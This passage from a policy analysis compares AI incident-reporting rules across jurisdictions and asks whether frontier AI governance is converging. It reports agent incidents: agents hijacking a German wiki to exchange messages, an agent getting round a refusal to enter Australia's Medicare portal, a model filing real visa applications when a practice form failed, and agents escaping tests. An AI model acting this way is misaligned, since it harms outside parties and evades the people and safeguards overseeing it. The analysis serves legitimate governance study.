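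California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the Act covered even this one, because the breach caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

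OpenAI also sent the Commission a formal report about a dormant German wiki that the company's agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. Australian officials, by contrast, got a tip-off in a public inbox. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission would not disclose when OpenAI filed the report, so the case does not show that a legal duty produces faster notice.

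Australia learned of the Hugging Face breach before it learned that another OpenAI agent had entered its own Medicare portal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned organisations about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July, five weeks after the agent entered the portal. The directorate did not explain how it had learned of the American case, and it may simply have read the public statements.

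In the summer of 2026, AISI, a British government institute, published an account of agents that had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during its capability tests. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers, so it would not have required AISI to report the events to Brussels. Britain has no general reporting duty of its own, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

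| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who disclosed it | OpenAI to the agency, then Albanese to the public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, Services Australia and the ASD, followed by a government review | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR | AISI; no outside investigation documented |
| Foreign authorities informed | Services Australia | The European Commission | None documented |
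| Where the record is silent | Whether Washington knew before the announcement | Whether OpenAI told other governments directly | Whether AISI warned other governments before publishing |

### Reports that nobody has to combine

Each of these authorities saw only part of what agents were doing that year. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, no requirement for anyone to combine such reports from different developers, and no duty to report near misses. An earlier comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act had identified the same gaps, so these gaps are not limited to countries without frontier developers.

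Two minor incidents show what a combined record could reveal. The Medicare agent was refused and got around the refusal. An Anthropic model was told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy would not load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The two cases suggest that agents from different developers may respond to a blocked task by finding an unauthorised way to finish it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they would justify asking other developers whether they had seen the same behaviour.

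Private firms have started collecting such cases. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that the exact model and version were disclosed for only 12% of the incidents. Without those details, an analyst cannot tell whether two incidents involved the same model.

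The nearest official equivalent is a set of voluntary American practices. The standards agency NIST and two security agencies published them in October 2026 for developers that train and test advanced agents. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes, and the practices set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Officials could use these reports to compare companies. But in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objects that the practices are written for developers and evaluators, although about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. Services Australia was one of those outside parties, and a foreign agency in its position would still depend on the US government to pass on a warning.

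GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those in training and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases and a way to share the lessons across the industry. This would work only if companies were candid, but Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. GovAI therefore suggests testing legal protection for early reports, and Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

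### Was this the crisis that governance needed?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global AI governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of the argument, such progress also requires existing institutions to build on.

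Governments did a great deal between August and December, but the incidents did not cause all of it. Fortune (2026) described the EU's new enforcement effort as coming soon after shocking safety failures. The timing is right, but the AI Act had already set the August start date. The break-ins did prompt the Commission's later requests for information about them. The US–China incident channel came out of trade talks, so the break-ins can only partly explain it. The twenty-country call for control mentioned models escaping from tests, but it appeared two days before Albanese's announcement, so public anger over Medicare cannot have prompted it.

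The clearest effect was in Australia, where the government set up a review of the Medicare incident on 24 September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations 47 days later. It promised a new regulator and agreed to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The incident gave the government a reason to go faster and further, but some of this work was already under way. The *Terms of Reference* issued by the prime minister's department (PM&C) mentions national AI standards in development and Australian engagement on common international standards for incident reporting.

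The Australian review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

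The United States also reacted quickly. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must report incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. NIST and the security agencies published their practices the next day, too soon for them to have come out of that meeting.

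The incidents therefore led several governments to adopt new measures at home within weeks, but none of these measures requires one government to warn another. This is consistent with Chatham House's claim that rapid global progress needs a crisis, but does little to test it, because only rapid global progress without a crisis would refute it. The known harm in 2026 was also small, so a defender could say that the real crisis had not happened yet. The claim would be more useful if its supporters said in advance how much harm would count as a crisis.

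There is better evidence that existing institutions help. The EU could send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests in October because it already had a statute, an office and a place to send reports, while Australia had to start with a review. A government facing a serious incident would need a working channel within hours, which is a good reason to set one up beforehand.

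## How similar the rules really are

Officials in the EU, California, South Korea and Australia now all talk about testing frontier models, managing severe risks and reporting incidents. But in 2026 OpenAI filed a formal incident report with the EU and only sent Australia an email.

Countries' AI rules can be similar in vocabulary, form, duties or force, and they often match at one of these levels but differ at another. Much of the disagreement among the main studies of these rules arises because they cover different levels and countries.

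### What governments mean by "safety"

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. The texts include the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each collection, a program recorded which terms appeared together within the same 15-word span.

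To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

**NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)**

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. In an invented example, "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "health" in 50, and both in 25. By chance, both would appear in about 5 windows, so they appear together five times as often as expected. The score is log₂ 5 ÷ −log₂ 0.025, or about 0.44.

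| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang also scored how strongly each term was connected to other well-connected terms. Conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for checking a product before sale, scored highest in the European texts. Education, employment and finance scored highest in the American texts, and generated content and labelling in the Chinese texts.

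Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

The European result draws on plenty of text, since "health" appears in 975 windows and "safety" appears in 715 of those. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, and a single mention produces 15 windows because the window moves one word at a time. The strongest American association therefore seems to rest on one mention. Translation also explains some of the contrast with China, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which English texts can separate.

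The claim that alignment is impossible goes well beyond these data. The texts cover AI in general, including hiring and online content, and few deal only with frontier models. Two governments can also mean different things by "safety" and still agree that a model shouldn't help anyone make nerve gas. The study does give good reason to distrust a declaration that promises "safe AI" without specifying what developers must test.

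### Twenty countries and their definitions

Schwab and colleagues looked for similarity in the AI middle powers, counting the EU as one of their twenty jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms for every country. They found 101 relevant instruments, from statutes to national strategies, and coded 382 provisions in four areas:

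- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

They recorded where a country had no rule as well as where it had one. An AI tool helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI, but their definitions differ. More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions leave out the ability to perform many different tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many describe only the kind of content a model produces. Definitions are rarest in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Three-quarters of those instruments regulate these models without defining them.

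Rules that address the same danger can also differ in what they require. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of a rule against losing control of an AI system. Under the United Arab Emirates' ethics principles, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The assessment used in the Australian state of New South Wales checks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice specifies when developers should not proceed. A company that had a person approve every critical action would meet India's guideline, but it could still fail the New South Wales assessment if it could not shut the system down.

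Shared vocabulary spreads fastest through diplomatic texts. Support for the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier models grew from 21 countries in September 2026 to more than 30 by mid-October, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. None of the new signatories had to change a law to join.

### Statutes, guidance and executive decisions

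Governments regulate AI in very different ways. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) contrasts the EU's comprehensive statute with American executive decisions and British regulation by sector. The US Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June and restored it three weeks later, without needing a new law for either decision. In Britain, the financial regulator deals with AI in banks, the Information Commissioner with personal data and Ofcom with telecoms.

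The middle powers are just as varied. About half of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding AI instrument of their own. A quarter of the 101 instruments in the study cover a single sector, most often finance. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI existed before they took on that work.

The evaluation institute has spread more widely than any other form, with eleven of the twenty jurisdictions now having a body that tests or evaluates AI. Governments can set one up fairly easily because it can start work without a statute.

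### Four duties in nine texts

CSIS makes the strongest claim that the duties are similar. It compared the measures and scope of nine texts, covering developments up to June 2026. Six were American state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposed transparency framework.

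Under all nine texts, developers are required, or promise, to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks. Nearly all the texts also cover security, and most protect whistleblowers.

CSIS concludes that a consensus is emerging on how to govern a frontier model, but finds large differences in what the rules cover.

| | American state texts | EU rules |
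|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Only developers in California's SB 53, New York and Massachusetts; outside evaluators too in Illinois and Michigan; operators of computing clusters in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Model providers, with light duties for companies that retrain a model |
| Model size | Mostly above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a revenue test; Michigan uses training costs | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or smaller if the Commission designates the model |
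| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control; most add loss of control | The same dangers, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 or 100 casualties, depending on the bill, or over $1 billion in damage | Broader harms, including one death, serious disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage |

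The difference in model size greatly affects how many models each set of rules covers. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the EU's heaviest duties covered about eighteen models and California's at most three. The true numbers are probably higher because developers often keep their training figures secret.

The comparison of catastrophes is less reliable. CSIS compares the American definition of a catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which decides when a company must file a report. A closer American counterpart is California's "critical safety incident," which also triggers a report and can in some cases involve a single death. The EU list is still broader, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

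CSIS's choice of texts also makes agreement look wider than it is. Only three of the nine are enacted statutes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed their bills. The other three, from the EU, the Seoul summit and Anthropic, are voluntary or only a proposal, although the EU's code supports binding duties. The six state bills also draw on one another, so their similarity is much weaker evidence of agreement than similarity among six national laws would be.

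The sample includes no Asian law. Adding South Korea might remove publication from the list of common measures, because the Korean Act requires developers to report on their risk management to the government. China likewise relies on security assessments and filings with regulators. Assessing and reducing risks would probably stay on the list in some form, but publishing a safety framework may be mainly an American and European practice.

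Schwab and colleagues' wider sample gives some support to the idea of a common core. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven cover all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area. The duties are also typically undemanding. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 let an organisation assess itself, and most of those that require safety tests don't specify what counts as passing. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

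### How many of the rules bind anyone

The rules differ most in legal force. Of the 382 provisions, 22% are in binding law, and more than half of those come from the EU and Brazil. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. Of the 27 on incident reporting, three place a binding duty on the company that provides the AI, and all three are in EU law.

Schwab and colleagues count 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four of which can enforce rules: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has only been proposed in a bill. Of the eleven evaluation bodies, only the AI Office can act on what it finds.

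These figures come from a draft working paper that is inconsistent about South Korea. According to its summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the evaluation chapter lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. The twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, and the four areas come partly from EU law, which gives the EU an advantage in the scoring.

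The sample leaves out the United States and China, so it does not cover California's law or China's controls on AI services. A low share of binding rules is also less surprising in countries where no frontier developer has its headquarters, because these countries can regulate sales in their own markets but have less power over how a company trains a model.

The 22% share is also a poor measure of how strong regulation is. Each section of a document counts once, so a duty backed by fines in the hundreds of millions counts as much as a paragraph in a strategy. France and Germany score low because the researchers coded their domestic rules separately from the EU law that binds companies there. Also, 55 provisions only make recommendations but come from bodies with enforcement powers, so a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice on AI can expect to be questioned about it at the next inspection.

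Even a binding duty may change little if companies carry it out badly. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies that had all published safety frameworks. The best company scored 34% for risk management, so publishing a framework did not guarantee good safety practices.

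### One incident under five sets of rules

The table compares what would follow from the same invented incident in five jurisdictions, under the rules known in late 2026. A developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion has a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In March 2027, an agent built on the model escapes the developer's control and enters a hospital's network, the hospital's systems fail, and a patient dies.

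| | Threshold for frontier duties | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | The model's provider | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 for a death | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
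| New York, from 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The developer | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria in a draft notice | Nobody, under the AI Framework Act | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying an order; none for failing to report |
| China | No compute threshold | The operator of the affected network, under general cybersecurity rules | 4 hours for larger incidents; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases |

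Suppose the developer learns of the death at noon on Monday 1 March. If it has signed the EU's code, its first report is due by Wednesday. New York would require a report by Thursday noon and California by 16 March. If more patients were in imminent danger, both states would require one by Tuesday noon. In China, the operator of the affected network would have until 1 p.m. or 4 p.m. on Monday.

China's deadline is the shortest, but its rule covers network failures whether or not AI caused them. The hospital might report an outage before anyone knew that an agent was responsible. Separate Chinese rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover. Neither set of rules clearly requires the developer to explain how it lost control of the model, which is what regulators elsewhere would most want to know.

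Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea's AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines call for financial companies there to report AI incidents to their supervisor immediately, but these would not apply to a hospital. A draft notice for developers above the compute threshold was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may fill part of the gap.

The fines differ even more than the deadlines. The EU's maximum for this developer is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. If the developer expected a report to cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, staying silent would save it money in California if it faced only one fine, but could cost it much more than reporting in the EU. A company may, however, care more about its reputation than about either fine.

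Small changes to the scenario affect which governments would receive a report. If the agent copies patient records but nobody is hurt, the developer might still have to report a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU. California would probably not require a report, since its rule on loss of control depends on death or injury. If the patient dies but the model took only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's rule still applies, but California's and New York's do not. China's rule applies to models of any size. The rules are most alike for a deadly accident involving one of the largest models. They differ more for smaller models and for less harmful incidents that could serve as warnings.

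Even specialists disagree about some of these details. CSIS gives Illinois the same 15-day deadline as California, while Fischer and Presta give it 72 hours. A developer with customers in several states would have to settle which deadline applies before an incident, because checking the statute afterward could make it miss the shorter one.

### The case that convergence is real

Supporters of this view can point out how quickly a common core has appeared. Safety frameworks went from company practice to Californian law in two years. According to CSIS, the state bills also came to resemble one another as they lost their most unusual provisions in the legislatures.

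This similarity matters even though it covers few countries, because only a few companies develop frontier models and most governments have none to supervise. If the EU and a few American states require the same basic safety work from those companies, their rules can affect models that people use everywhere. Similar requirements also mean that a developer can prepare one risk assessment and adapt it for several regulators.

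The rules also overlap on the gravest risks. The American bills and the EU's code all cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and a non-binding Chinese risk framework from 2025 lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech may find it easier to cooperate on these dangers, because none of them benefits if a terrorist acquires a biological weapon.

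Countries can reach similar results by different means. If developers cooperate, CAISI's voluntary tests may find the same flaw in a model as the Commission's compulsory ones. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. According to Observer, developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, and review would become a condition of entering the market once the process had proved effective. Such a body could do much of what a European regulator does without the United States passing its own version of the AI Act.

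Financial regulators in several countries back their guidance on AI with rules that aren't specific to AI. Schwab and colleagues found that this guidance relied on rules against money laundering in Israel, consumer protection rules in the Emirates, and rules on keeping services running in Britain. In each country, a supervisor could follow up with a firm that ignored the guidance. A comparison limited to AI statutes would not include any of these rules.

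### The case that convergence is overstated

Critics reply that governments agree mostly on the easy requirements. CSIS itself describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. California and New York gave up the shutdown duty and compulsory audits, and New York also removed a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk. The texts became more similar partly because they became weaker. A developer can comply with all four shared measures and still release a model that another developer would consider too dangerous.

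Agreement on grave risks also looks weaker in the actual rules. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a system can do. Only one deals with weapons of mass destruction, and none deals with offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition specifies a capability level at which it takes effect, and more than half don't specify who would detect a breach. This does not contradict CSIS, because a duty to assess a danger is different from a ban. But negotiators who wanted an international ban on dangerous capabilities would find few national laws to build on.

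The third objection concerns institutions. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that guidance is outpacing implementation and that nobody has settled who is responsible for making trust in AI work in practice. Governments, companies and researchers are also developing their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Komaitis adds that regulators risk depending on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. If so, identical laws could still work very differently in two countries when only one has staff who can challenge a developer's risk assessment.

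The European and American methods also lead to different results when a company refuses to be tested, because the Commission can fine it and CAISI cannot. American officials have other tools, as the suspension of Mythos and Fable showed, but there is no published rule for when they will use them.

### Which disagreements remain

Much of this dispute arises because the studies measure different things. CSIS finds similar duties in American and European texts, and Schwab and colleagues find little binding force in a group of countries that excludes the United States, so both findings can be true. Schwab and colleagues say that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", but by "form" they mean that governments address the same four areas, and the legal instruments vary widely. Guo and Zhang's evidence concerns meaning, so it cannot show whether two laws require the same test.

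Even if everyone used the same levels, they could still disagree, for example about whether to count countries or developers. Rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois cover a small part of the world's population but many of the leading frontier companies. A company lawyer could reasonably call those rules a common standard. A health official in Kenya could just as reasonably say that little has converged, because she has no right to the reports and no authority that can act on them. Counting developers is better for judging whether models are becoming safer, while counting countries is better for judging who can hold a developer to account.

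Researchers also need better evidence on whether different instruments have the same effect. They could follow one model through several evaluations and compare what access each government obtained, what it found and what the developer changed. They could also check whether one incident led to equally prompt and detailed reports in Brussels and Sacramento. Much of this information is confidential, so governments would have to publish more of it or let independent researchers see it.

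The hardest disagreement is over what shared wording will lead to. Optimists expect it to become shared duties and then enforceable law, as company safety frameworks did in California. Pessimists expect governments to use it as a substitute for law. Within about two years, safety frameworks became law, which supports the optimists, but compulsory audits and deployment limits were dropped, which supports the pessimists.

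The existing studies don't provide enough evidence to choose between them, because convergence means growing similarity and most of the evidence doesn't show change over time. Schwab and colleagues record the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026. Guo and Zhang combine texts from three years without tracking changes between them. CSIS does follow several bills through successive drafts, so the evidence that rules have grown more alike is strongest for the American states. Testing for convergence in the rest of the world would require repeating the twenty-jurisdiction count with the same method in a few years. If the number of provisions had grown but the share in binding law were still about 22%, guidance and binding law would have grown at roughly the same rate.
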